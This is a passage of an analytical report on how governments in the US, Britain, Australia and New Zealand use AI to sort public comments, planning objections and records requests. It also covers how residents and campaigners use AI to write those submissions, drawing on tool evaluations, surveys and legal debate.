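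The Department of Transportation's *CAFE public comments* gives more technical detail about an earlier prototype, which the department tried on comments about fuel-economy standards for cars. The engineers tested seven fairly small language models, which had to label each comment as legal, compliance, economics, technology or other. Other ways of prompting gave inconsistent results, so the engineers had the models check one category at a time, starting with legal. If the legal label fit, the program applied it and moved on to the next comment. A letter that challenged the department's authority and also found an error in its cost estimate would therefore have gone to the lawyers, and the economists might never have seen it.

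The engineers also built a version with older machine-learning methods. It split each text into passages before sorting them, which partly avoided this problem. The engineers described the project as a prototype that did not represent the department's current method, and the project's description includes no accuracy figure for either version.

The IRS has no AI tool for comments. Its lawyers told GAO in February 2026 that other IRS offices had discussed developing one and that they would first need to assess whether AI analysis would satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act.

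Since October 2025, EPA has told commenters on its website that AI may identify substantive comments, separate and sort the arguments, and summarise individual comments, while people supervise the process and draft the responses. But National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found that EPA's own inventory lists a pilot in which its Region 8 office uses generative AI to summarise comments and prepare draft responses. The two accounts may be consistent if EPA regards a response as human-drafted when an official rewrites the model's version, or if the pilot covers only regional decisions. Either way, a commenter who relied on the website would not expect AI to draft responses.

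A slide presentation from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) promotes software as able to analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes and present them in "argument groupings". Officials would then select the arguments they believe should be in the final rule, and edit and submit the draft. The presentation describes hopes for the software and is not evidence that it works or that the department has finished a rule this way.

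None of these agencies' descriptions includes an accuracy figure, whereas Britain's government has published tests of its own tool, Consult. The nearest American evidence comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which tried language models on comments about environmental reviews. The laboratory called simple chatbot use "unreliable" because the results were inconsistent and hard to explain, and warned that it could add to experts' work. Its researchers then broke the job into smaller tasks, such as summarising a letter and extracting each concern with a quotation that a reviewer can check against the letter.

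For legal purposes, the most useful figure would be the share of significant arguments that a tool finds. Even a tool that finds a high share can be likely to miss at least one. Suppose a docket contains 40 significant arguments, each made by only one commenter, and a tool has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, it has an 87% chance of missing at least one. With a 99% chance of finding each argument, the risk is still about one in three. The risk falls if several people make each argument, but the objection that surprises an agency in court may well be one that few people made.

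FedScoop quotes a related warning from a representative of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, about an earlier pilot that the Transportation Department's pipeline safety agency had planned. The representative argued that software that ranks comments by relevance could miss a point officials never considered. Such rankings tend to depend on what the agency already thinks the rule is about.

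Officials who use AI often seem aware of its limits. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026) reports on 26 interviews with staff at state and federal agencies. They hoped AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them take better account of what the public thinks, but worried about accuracy, lost nuance and the time needed to check the output. One said that AI worked more like "an indexing tool" that showed them where to look, and did not tell them what was in the letters. Using AI this way is less risky than relying on a summary because the official still reads the original passages, though a poor index can also leave some unread.

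### Comments that only a model has read

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". Few people would argue that the head of an agency must read every comment. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about prices at stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it accepted that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. Agencies have long relied on staff and contractors to do this for comments, and the dispute is over whether a language model can take their place.

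Those who would allow it start from that history. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that software now does the sorting contractors used to do by hand, and does it rather effectively. The Act does not specify who must read a comment, and human readers get tired and miss things too. One official told Erickson about being "worn down after 1.3 million comments". On this view, a court should look at the published response. If the response answers every significant point with good reasons, the agency has done what the law requires, whatever software it used.

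Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, accepts part of this argument. He compares language models to junior lawyers and research assistants, whose work can be useful if a manager reviews it properly. But he doubts that an official can review a model's work on a large docket this way. An official can easily check a model's description of one court case, but may have to read all 40,000 comments in a docket to check that a summary has left nothing out, in which case the model has saved no work.

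Ascher suggests two ways around the problem. An agency could run the model on comments from a past rule and compare its output with what staff found at the time, or it could check whether the model's summary of a new docket includes a sample of comments that staff had independently judged significant. Both tests are sensible, and agencies could publish the results. But a test on old dockets can only count arguments that staff noticed, so it would not show whether the model finds arguments that people tend to miss.

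Ascher and Lewis make a stronger case against relying on a model in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. They cite a federal appeals court's warning that dependence on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments, and they argue that a model's summary could be skewed in the same way. They also note that courts already require agencies to explain and defend the mathematical models behind their rules. By analogy, an agency would have to explain how it chose a language model, what instructions it gave and how it checked the results.

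Ascher and Lewis mainly criticize rubber-stamping. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. Ascher and Lewis report that its plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each comment. At that rate, an official would get through all 44,821 digital asset comments in about seven and a half minutes. Few lawyers would say that counts as considering the comments, but the DOGE plan is an extreme case, and they leave open how far their standards apply to milder uses such as sorting.

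Much of their argument depends on models making mistakes, and that part is likely to weaken as models improve. Aida's argument in *Ticking the Boxes* would hold even if models were perfectly accurate. She holds that the law requires written responses partly because writing one forces an official to think. An official who has to explain why an objection is wrong sometimes discovers that it is right. If a model reads the comment and drafts the reply, the agency can publish an excellent answer without anyone there having thought about the objection.

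Aida acknowledges that officials are often so attached to a proposal by the time comments arrive that they hardly engage with them anyway, but argues that AI could make this worse. A junior employee told to rebut every critical comment may develop doubts while writing and report them to their manager, whereas a model given the same instruction is more likely to just write the rebuttals. This seems to describe the incentive correctly, but an agency could also instruct a model to look for the strongest objections, and a model that did this well might expose officials to more criticism than a tired contractor would.

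The two sides disagree about what "consideration" means. If it means giving a reasoned answer to every significant point, the dispute is mostly about accuracy, and good test results could settle it. No accuracy figure would be enough if a responsible official must have engaged with the objection. This second reading fits the Act's wording a little better, but courts have rarely had to choose between the two, because until recently an agency could hardly produce a reasoned answer unless a person had thought about the point.

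No court appears to have ruled on comments that only a model read. The closest case in Sidley (2026), a law firm's review of AI developments, concerned the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants, a process in which government staff had used ChatGPT. The case gives limited guidance because it centered on claims that the terminations were unconstitutional and did not involve the duty to consider comments.

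A challenger would also struggle to find out what an agency had done. Since a later *Morgan* decision in 1941, courts have generally refused to let litigants question officials about how they reached a decision. Aida therefore wants agencies to disclose when they use AI on comments, and perhaps which models and prompts they use. Coglianese is comfortable with using AI to sort comments, but he told Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, that the case for transparency grows as AI gets closer to informing major policy decisions.

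Some groups have gone to court for this information. Student Defense, a legal advocacy organisation, filed a records request in July 2025 asking whether and how the Education Department uses AI to analyse comments. It received no response and sued in October. Democracy Forward, another legal group, has sued over records about the use of AI in deregulation. Without such records, a challenger's best evidence will usually be a significant comment that the agency failed to answer, the kind that persuaded five justices in *Ohio v. EPA*.

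## Planning objections and local consultations in Britain and New Zealand

Objector, a British website, helps residents oppose building projects near their homes. Its software scans a planning application and ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact. If it finds valid grounds, the resident can pay £45 for a "planning objection toolkit" of letters, reports, speeches and video, according to Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, says Objector launched at the end of 2025 and offers videos for lobbying councillors and speeches for planning committees.

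Public bodies in Britain have their own tools, of which the best documented is Consult. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, built it to sort responses to public consultations. Objector and Consult probably seldom handle the same text, because objections to a housing scheme go to the local council, while Consult's published tests concern government policy. PlanAI is more likely to handle text from Objector, because it analyses what residents write about developments and planning policies. It was commissioned by a planning service that two councils in and around Cambridge share. In Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025), Tumi Hawkins, the lead councillor for planning in South Cambridgeshire, said PlanAI was already saving planners a substantial amount of time. This is weaker evidence than the tests of Consult, because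 Hawkins spoke for one of the councils that commissioned the tool.

The Incubator for AI has also built Extract, which turns old planning maps and documents into digital data. This work doesn't involve judging what the public wrote.

### What a council must do with an objection

An English council must decide planning applications in line with its published development plan unless other planning reasons (material considerations) justify a different decision. Planning Signal, a commercial website for objectors, lists loss of privacy or light, highway safety, noise, design and harm to heritage as examples of these considerations. Councils usually disregard objections about a lost view or a fall in house prices. People normally have 21 days to comment, and councils almost always disregard anonymous letters.

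The council must take relevant points into account, but it doesn't have to reply to each objector. A planning officer usually summarises the objections in a report and recommends a decision. If the council refuses permission, the applicant can appeal to a government inspector, who will look for evidence behind each reason for refusal. If 300 letters warn that a new estate will lower house prices and one shows that drivers leaving the site could not see oncoming traffic, the council could defend a refusal only with the letter about traffic.

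Objectors have no such appeal if the council grants permission. They can only ask a court to review the decision, for example on the ground that the council overlooked a material consideration. The officer therefore has much the same problem as US federal staff, who must find the important argument among thousands of comments. The number of objections can still affect who decides, because many councils have sent applications to a committee of elected councillors once it reaches a set total.

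Objector's ranking suits this law. A resident who would have complained about house prices may write about road safety instead, which helps the officer if the danger is real. Land Journal points out that applicants used to have professional consultants while residents did not, and that AI has narrowed this gap. But Objector can sell a toolkit only when its software finds a valid ground, so the company has a reason to find one even in a weak case. Officers also need longer to dismiss an argument based on planning policy than a complaint about a view.

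Residents don't need to pay for AI-written objections. The newsletter Longwall describes people in Facebook groups exchanging tips on how to prompt a chatbot to write them. Local plans, in which councils set out where new building may go, also attract AI-written responses. Schmitz and colleagues list UK consultations on these plans among their ten illustrative cases of institutions flooded with submissions, and report that the responses have increased in both number and complexity. They included a case only if an official or another credible source attributed the change to AI, and they make no causal claims of their own.

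### How Consult sorts responses

Analysts traditionally read a sample of the responses to a consultation, list the common themes, and then read every response and record which themes appear in it. Consult follows roughly the same steps. It first runs a topic model, software that looks for recurring subjects, over all the answers to a question and produces a long list of themes. In the version the Scottish Government used, it then condensed this list.

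Officials review the themes before Consult uses them. They can merge, split, add or rename themes, and they see example answers for each. The Scottish officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they needed that detail for their decisions. They found this stage exhausting. An engineer had to make their changes, each round produced new documents, and they feared that any mistake would be permanent.

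A language model then assigns each answer to one or more of the approved themes. An official sees the answer beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices ticked, and changes any ticks that look wrong. A dashboard counts how often each theme appears and lets officials go back to the original answers.

Consult's published tests use an F1 score to measure how closely its choice of themes matches an official's. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult adds a wrong theme or misses a right one. Suppose someone supports licensing cosmetic clinics because of safety, training and hygiene. Consult ticks safety and training, and the official adds hygiene. Consult's precision is 1 because both themes it ticked were right, and its recall is 2/3 because it found two of the three. The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.8. The evaluators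 average the scores over all answers and treat the official's choice as correct, although people often disagree about themes.

### Two tests on live consultations

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). More than 2,000 people responded to its six questions, according to AI News' *AI tool speeds up government feedback experts urge caution*. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) gives the results of a larger test on responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform disability benefits.

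| | Cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Officials checking Consult's choices | 6 | 125 |
| Answers checked | All, by one person each | 17,000 by two people, 70,738 by one |
| Answers left unchanged by a single reviewer | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1 score against a single reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Themes added by reviewers | 1,671 | 19,047 |
| Themes removed by reviewers | 763 | 6,498 |
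| Median time per answer | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |

These are good results for a difficult task. In both tests, reviewers added themes more than twice as often as they removed them. If the reviewers were right, Consult's most common error was missing something a person had said. But the Incubator for AI suggests that reviewers may assign themes more readily than Consult does.

The evaluators put more weight on the order of the themes than on exact counts, since policy staff mostly want to know which concerns are most common. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult's errors had a negligible effect on the order, but in their own example, from the second question, the reviewers' corrections reversed the top two themes. Consult had counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, and the corrected counts were 250 and 329. The same three themes stayed at the top, but a minister who asked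 for the public's main concern would have received a different answer. On two other questions, one theme moved five places out of 16.

In the disability benefits test, Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. Two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of answers and had an F1 score of 0.710 against each other, both lower than Consult's figures. But every reviewer saw the themes Consult had ticked before making any changes, which favours Consult in this comparison. Suppose Consult labels 100 answers and two reviewers each change 27 of them, with no overlap. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 73 answers, but they agree with each other on only 46. Consult would appear closer to both reviewers even if all their changes were right.

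The two figures also come from different phases of the test. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes after the double review and before single reviewers produced the 0.816. For answers from a campaign on a third-party website, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against people in the double review, slightly below the 0.48 that people scored against each other, but about 0.86 in the later single review. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. The themes may have been clearer, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept Consult's choices.

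The low campaign scores show that the reviewers weren't just clicking "save". But a fairer test would hide Consult's choices from some reviewers and compare their results with those of the other reviewers. This would take little extra work, since the department had already found 125 people to do the reading.

### Views that few people hold

Consult counts themes instead of writing a free-form summary, so it is fairly good at preserving a minority view that has its own theme. If 12 people mention a risk to rural clinics and that risk is a listed theme, the dashboard should show a count of about 12. The greater danger is that the list omits the theme.

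In the Scottish test, reviewers could mark an answer as "Other" if it gave a reason that no listed theme covered. Reviewers used the label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Without their check, the dashboard would have recorded those people as giving no reason when the reviewers thought they had given one. Some of the 793 uses did not reflect a missing theme, because reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity or when they overlooked an existing theme.

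When the reviewers went back to these answers, they often found that Consult's original long list had covered the points, which were lost when Consult or the officials shortened it. In the disability benefits consultation, officials chose their themes from the long list, and reviewers marked only 4.5% of answers as "None of the above", compared with 14% given an added "Other" in Scotland. The two consultations are too different to compare directly, but one would expect choosing from the long list to leave fewer answers without a theme.

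The Incubator for AI takes the low rate of 4.5% as reassurance that officials had overlooked no common theme. That is reasonable, but 4.5% of 70,738 answers is about 3,200, which could contain hundreds of uncommon themes. Consult had no "None of the above" option for flagging them. The test of theme order can't show whether any were missed, because it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.

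The evaluators checked whether Consult treated disabled people's answers differently. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from those who did not, and the F1 scores for the two groups were almost identical. This is good evidence that the tool didn't systematically overlook disabled respondents, but it can't show whether Consult missed a problem that only a few of them had, such as a rule that would harm people with one rare condition.

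Officials can lower this risk by reading the answers that fit no theme well, but doing so reduces the savings. The government's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that analysing about 500 consultations a year costs £20 million, and reports that in initial testing Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods. On those figures, the average consultation would cost £40,000 by existing methods and £100 with Consult, which is too little to pay for much checking. At 19 seconds each, the 70,738 answers in the single review would take one person about ten weeks, and more than a fifth of them took over a minute.

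The Scottish officials said they would rather not check every answer in future, though they still wanted some human review. One member of the public quoted in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* approved of "the human touch, the constant checking of it". A department that wants the full savings would have to give up much of that checking. A sensible compromise would be to check a random sample, plus every answer that Consult labels as having no reason, because so many of Consult's mistakes in the Scottish test were under that label.

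### A council in New Zealand and a go-kart track in Sydney

A smaller public body can use AI and still have people read every submission. In New Zealand, a council covering Alexandra and Cromwell used AI to find common themes in submissions on its plans, including water charges and the future of an outdoor pool, and to see how priorities differed between wards and demographic groups. The mayor said in the Otago Daily Times article *AI being used in plan submission process* that elected members had been reading all the submissions as they arrived, and that the AI was there "to supplement and not replace" this work. Members will therefore still see any argument the software misses, as long as there are few enough submissions for them to read.

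The City of Sydney in Australia received many more submissions. Hyper Karting runs an electric go-kart track on the fifth level of a car park in Moore Park, near two stadiums. The city had approved the track for five years, but in early 2026 planners refused a two-year extension. They argued that drivers would soon need the 298 parking spaces it occupied, because parking on nearby grass was being phased out. The operators requested a formal review and appealed to their followers on social media. According to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, supporters "aided by AI" then made 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for governments to build tools for handling mass participation, doesn't say how many people used AI.

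The operator said that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read. That is an average of about 94 words each. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, one person could read them all in 24 hours, or a little over three working days. The 45-day figure is plausible only if staff spend five or six minutes on each submission, perhaps to log it, remove private details and record its arguments. The council was flooded by the number of submissions rather than their length. People who ask a chatbot for a formal letter usually get much more than 94 words, so many supporters probably wrote a few lines themselves or asked for something short.

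RadicalxChange also says the previous record for a development application in the city was 800 submissions. That is doubtful, because the organiser of a petition against a 24-hour McDonald's reported in *Council mtg re Maccas Wed 15 Oct 5pm* that the council had received over 1,400. If the organiser is right, the go-kart track drew less than three times the previous record, rather than the more than four times implied by RadicalxChange's figure.

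The supporters appear to be a real community. Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back* reports that the track has had more than 500,000 visitors since 2021 and that the refusal put over 150 jobs at risk. Fewer than one submission for every 130 visitors is a believable response to a public appeal. The organiser was also open about its interest, unlike the unnamed funders of the campaign against Southern California's appliance rules. This doesn't prove that every name is genuine, but the city could check by contacting a random sample of the people listed.

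The council can infer from the number that many people like the track enough to spend a few minutes defending it. That is somewhat relevant to the public benefit of keeping it open, although half a million visits had already shown that the track was popular. The number doesn't show what most residents want, because the operator appealed to its own followers and nobody made a similar appeal to people who might need somewhere to park.

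The submissions also have little bearing on the reason for the refusal unless they contain facts about parking. Hyper Karting's strongest argument cited official transport data suggesting that the car park had filled up only a few times across 84 major events since 2022. The planners could answer that the grass parking was still open during those events. One submission estimating demand after the grass areas close would have helped them more than another thousand messages of support. Staff could reasonably group the messages that only express support, report the total, and spend their time on submissions that address parking, noise or transport.

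### Delays and changed decisions

Longwall argues that low-quality AI material risks slowing planning decisions and obscuring genuine local concerns. It cites an application for new homes in the Midlands that drew more than 500 objection emails from a single source, a heavy load for a planning officer. Land Journal observes that officers now commonly receive large volumes of nearly identical material. Neither source shows how many different points the submissions made or whether they delayed decisions. If the wording is nearly identical, de-duplication software would remove much of the work.

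Measuring the delay caused by AI-written objections would require comparing similar applications that received many of them with ones that received few or none. Official statistics on planning speed would be a poor guide, because English councils often agree a later deadline with the applicant, and decisions that meet it count as on time. Even before chatbots existed, controversial schemes attracted many objections and took longer to decide, so a simple comparison would overstate the delay caused by AI.

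Showing that AI changed a decision would be harder still. In Sydney, the Local Planning Panel was due to decide the go-kart review on 6 May 2026. City of Sydney's *Section 8.2 Review of Determination* (2026) lists the matter as determined but does not give the result. Even if the panel reversed the refusal, the parking data could explain its decision just as well as the 3,682 submissions could. Clover Moore, the lord mayor, had publicly favoured keeping a popular attraction over making room for cars, but she noted that state law leaves most such decisions to professional assessors and gave her no say in the refusal.

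## Records requests in the United States, Britain and Australia

Sydney's planners could group thousands of messages supporting a go-kart track and report the total. A records officer can rarely group requests this way, because requests for different documents need separate searches. The officer also has few grounds for setting a request aside, because almost anyone may make one, usually without giving a reason.

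Requesters pay very little of what US federal agencies spend on records requests. The agencies spent about $611 million on processing requests and appeals in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That is roughly $370 for each request they closed. They collected $2.5 million in fees, or about $1.50 for each request they received.

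The work of answering a request depends largely on how much material it covers. A one-sentence request can cover a single contract or every email an office sent about a subject in 15 years. A chatbot can therefore add to the work by helping more people make requests, or by drafting a broader request than the person needed.

### Requests, staff and backlogs

Federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in fiscal 2024 and 1.7 million in fiscal 2025, both records. The backlog, meaning requests that have passed the legal deadline, grew by 27% in fiscal 2025 to 339,671. Meanwhile, the number of full-time FOIA staff fell from 5,628 to 4,823, or 14%. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, looked at 25 of the largest agencies and found a 16% fall in staff and the same 27% rise in backlogs. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report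 for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also gives figures for each agency, and some of them show how loosely the two changes fit together:

| Agency | Change in FOIA staff | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −54% | +84% |
| Treasury | −39% | No change |
| Veterans Affairs | −36% | +131% |
| Homeland Security | −30% | +19% |
| Defense | −1% | +42% |
| Small Business Administration | +51% | −73% |

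The loss of staff is the most likely explanation for the 84% increase in the Education Department's backlog of records requests. *A tale of two agencies* (Blutstein, 2026) reports that requests to the department rose by about 15%, from 4,560 to 5,266, which is far too little to account for the increase. But the Treasury lost more than a third of its FOIA staff without its backlog growing, and the Defense Department's backlog grew even though it kept nearly all of its staff.

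Agencies across the government closed about 72,000 fewer requests than they received, and the backlog grew by almost the same number. The average staff member closed 339 requests, up from 266 the year before. If the 805 lost staff had stayed and worked at the 2025 rate, they would have closed about 273,000 more, nearly four times the growth in the backlog. That estimate is probably too high, since overstretched staff may have closed the easiest requests first. The extra demand mattered too, because the backlog would also have shrunk if requests had stayed at their 2024 level and agencies had closed as many as they did.

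The annual figures do not separate AI-written requests from others, so it is unknown how much of that demand came from AI. The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause, because growth in requests slowed from 29% in fiscal 2023 to 25% in fiscal 2024 and 14% in fiscal 2025, while chatbots were becoming much more popular. More than half of the latest increase went to the Department of Homeland Security, which holds the immigration files that many people need for their own cases. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* quotes a Justice Department official who called the 2024 increase "unprecedented" but could not comment on specific causes.

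Appeals fit the AI explanation somewhat better. People who disagree with an agency's answer can appeal within the agency, and these appeals rose by 59% in fiscal 2025, to 32,059. An appeal is the kind of letter that chatbots readily offer to write. But 64% of the appeals also went to Homeland Security, and slower or less complete answers would lead to more appeals even if nobody used AI.

Former FOIA staff and lawyers interviewed for NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* blamed agencies' worse compliance on staff cuts and political pressure from the White House. Together, the figures suggest that AI explains a fairly small part of the growth in the backlog, though it could explain more if AI-written requests take much longer to answer. Agencies could easily check whether they do by adding an optional question about AI use to their request forms and comparing the hours they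 spend on requests written with and without AI.

### What FOIA officers say about AI-written requests

The best evidence on how officials experience these requests comes from an online survey that a subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee ran from January to March 2026. The committee is a panel of officials and outside requesters at the National Archives. The survey received 211 responses, 193 of them from eligible people, meaning those who had handled federal requests within the previous three years. The subcommittee recruited through a professional association and then through agency contacts, so people with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer.

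According to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), 46% of survey respondents said they had received AI-generated requests, 4% said they had not, and 50% did not know. Those who said yes, probably fewer than 90 people, were then asked what share of their requests AI had generated. More than half answered 10% or less, a quarter chose 11% to 25%, and nobody chose a figure above 75%. The average share was between about 9% and 22%, depending on whether one uses the bottom or the top of each range.

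Those averages exclude the half of respondents who did not know, and they give an officer with 50 requests a year the same weight as one with 50,000. They also do not measure extra demand, because a person who uses a chatbot to draft a request they would have written anyway raises the share of AI-written requests without raising the total.

Respondents described four main signs of AI:

- The language is formal, oddly worded or full of jargon, or it nearly matches the language of other requests.
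- Requests arrive too quickly for a person to have written them. One respondent reported 50 to 100 in a matter of minutes, and another reported 100 within seconds.
- The format is poor, with no clear scope, repeated errors, legal citations that are almost right, or stray strings of letters and numbers.
- The requester already has a reputation for sending requests in bulk.

Most of these signs are better evidence of automation than of AI. A simple script can send 100 requests in seconds, and nearly identical wording suggests a template, since language models tend to vary their phrasing. According to the committee's report, people have used letter generators and scripts for requests for years. Almost-right legal citations are a better clue, because language models often invent them, but people also misquote the law. AI use can also leave none of these signs, as when someone submits two clear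 sentences written by a chatbot. One respondent had used AI-detection software, and another had been told by the requester that AI was used. The others who reported recognising AI use seem to have relied on judgement, which the survey could not check.

Asked which requests were hardest to handle, respondents most often named particular kinds of record, above all emails, followed by vague requests and very large ones. Mass requests, the theme that included suspected AI and automation, came last of the seven. Some respondents also complained of nonsense requests, such as one that contained only the word "hello". One said that such requests had increased since the government opened a central portal on FOIA.gov, so a convenient web form may have caused some of the problems that people now attribute to chatbots.

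Respondents repeatedly cited a lack of resources. One office was telling requesters to expect a 12-month wait. A respondent from another agency said they had received no requests since February 2025, when the agency laid off the team that took in requests.

Respondents proposed remedies for AI-written requests that ranged from mild to severe. Some wanted to answer requests from the same sender together, or to call the sender and agree on what they needed. Others wanted to limit the number of requests per person, or to use software that would identify and delete AI-written requests. A number wanted proof that the requester was human, through a CAPTCHA or a change in the law, a step that California's SB 1159 would also take for records requests in that state.

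Deleting suspected AI requests would be hard to defend, because half of the officers surveyed could not say whether they had ever received an AI-written request. It would also block people who used a chatbot to write a clear request. A CAPTCHA is safer because it slows scripts regardless of what the request says, but a person using a chatbot can pass it in seconds.

The subcommittee adopted none of these ideas and recommended only that agencies regularly assess whether they have enough staff, contractors, technology and organisational support for their workload. According to the report, the problem may be the volume of requests that technology makes possible, whether or not AI wrote them. Respondents also said that the most successful way to handle a difficult request was to talk to the requester about narrowing it, which takes staff time. The subcommittee added technology to the recommendation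 after the May draft, which appears in slides from the FOIA Advisory Committee (2026). That draft covered only staffing and called for agencies to hire enough people "to eradicate any existing backlogs".

This seems the right priority, since more staff and better search tools help with every request, and agencies don't have to guess who wrote it. But the final wording only calls for agencies to assess their needs. An agency that has just chosen to lose half of its FOIA office can do the assessment without changing anything. Much depends on a separate proposal that Congress fund the work properly.

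### Bulk requesters and agencies' own software

Some of the largest senders are organisations. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) describes an investigation into Metric Media, a right-wing network of more than a thousand news sites filled with automatically generated articles. The network has filed thousands of records requests about subjects such as voter rolls, school curricula and transgender prisoners. Brian Timpone, a co-founder, said the investigators' count was too low. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, filed thousands of federal requests in 2024, sometimes several in a minute. A TikTok account has also urged people to send arbitrary requests to the immigration enforcement agency.

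The magazine presents these as automated campaigns and treats AI mainly as something that could make them worse. Its report does not show that a language model wrote any of the requests. Automation does not make the requests improper either. A think tank has the same right as a newspaper to request government emails, and Timpone has said his network only wants to hold government to account. The TikTok appeal is harder to defend, because a person who files an arbitrary request does not want the records.

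These campaigns also make up a small share of the national total, since even 10,000 requests would have been less than 1% of those that federal agencies received in 2024. They can still overwhelm the offices that receive them, particularly if each request asks for emails. Several survey respondents singled out one organisation for its bulk requests.

Almost 20% of US federal agencies also use some form of AI or machine learning to process requests, according to Columbia Journalism Review. AI can search more broadly than a keyword search, so a search for "layoffs" might also find an email about "reducing headcount". It can also suggest passages to redact before release. Britain's information regulator suggests using it to sort incoming requests and to find published records that already answer them.

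Routing mistakes matter least, because the office that wrongly receives a request can pass it on. Search and redaction mistakes are much harder for a requester to notice. Nearly 30% of the federal requests closed in fiscal 2025 ended with the agency saying it had no records, and the letter looks the same whether the records do not exist or the software failed to find them. A requester can see that something has been redacted but cannot tell whether the law protects it. Massoglia (2026), in *People are requesting more government records than ever*, quotes the National Archives' chief records officer warning that AI cannot replace a "professional's judgement" about what to withhold. Agencies could test for search and redaction errors by running the software on old requests that experienced staff have already answered, much as they could with comments on rules.

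### Three days to reply

Agencies can reduce a backlog more cheaply by making requesters do more. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, counted 26 cases in 2024 and 2025 in which an agency wrote to ask it to clarify or narrow a request. In 18 of them, the agency threatened to close the request if the group missed the deadline to respond.

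The Department of Energy used these "clarify or close" letters most. In August 2025 it told the group that a request for military greenhouse gas inventories from 2009 to 2023 had produced 92,823 potentially relevant pages. The department said it would consider the request "voluntarily withdrawn" unless the group narrowed it within three business days.

The burden was real, since reading that many pages at a minute each would take one person about nine months of full-time work. But a request is valid if staff can tell which records the person wants, and the Energy Department had already found these. An agency can charge extra fees for a request of more than 5,000 pages, but only after making at least three good-faith attempts to discuss its scope. The requester does not have to narrow it. The National Security Archive also says that none of the department's letters mentioned a right to appeal.

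A week before it sent the letter about the greenhouse gas inventories, the department announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it would close every request made before October 2024 unless the requester emailed within 30 days to keep it open. The notice covered 93 of the National Security Archive's requests, some more than ten years old. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued.

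The audit covers one organisation's correspondence, so it cannot show how common these letters are. Official statistics cannot show this either, because they count withdrawn requests without recording whether the requester chose to withdraw. Agencies recorded 1.8% of all closed requests as withdrawn in fiscal 2025. Blutstein's figures put the share at 39% for the Education Department, which had lost more than half of its FOIA staff. Requesters may have had good reasons to withdraw, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

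Nothing in the audit suggests that AI-written requests prompted the letters, and the National Security Archive blames understaffing. A three-day deadline would probably be a poor defence against automation, because an AI agent can answer within minutes on a public holiday, while a freelance reporter who is away for a week loses the request. The National Security Archive recommends giving people at least 30 working days to reply and a right of appeal whenever an agency threatens to close a request. Both changes would remove most of the unfairness, and staff could still ask people to narrow overly broad requests.

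### Britain's advice to treat AI requests like any others

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the freedom of information law, took a milder approach in 2026. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells public authorities that a request is valid even if a chatbot wrote all of it from a prompt, as long as it includes the name, address and description that the law has always required. Staff must still answer a request that cites nonexistent rulings, though they can politely correct the mistake.

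The ICO's guidance is based on what records officers have told it. They describe AI-written requests as long, repetitive and broad, with the actual question hard to find. They also report that a requester may paste the authority's reply into a chatbot and send back a long, complex email, which staff then have to check for a new question. The ICO says that AI "may explain" why many authorities received more requests in 2025, but it gives no count of AI-written requests.

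The guidance relies mostly on existing powers that deal with the effects of a request, whoever or whatever wrote it. Staff can ask the person to clarify an unclear request. They can refuse one that would cost too much to answer, but they must help the person write a narrower one. The limit for central government is £600, or 24 hours of work at the standard rate of £25 an hour. This covers time spent finding information but not redacting it.

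Staff can also refuse requests as vexatious, a legal category that includes those meant only to disrupt an authority's work. The ICO says this may apply when someone uses AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information, when a group uses it to send many related requests as a campaign, or when a request is excessively burdensome but can't be refused under the cost limit. If staff suspect that a bot is sending requests without human involvement, they can check whether the requester has given a real name.

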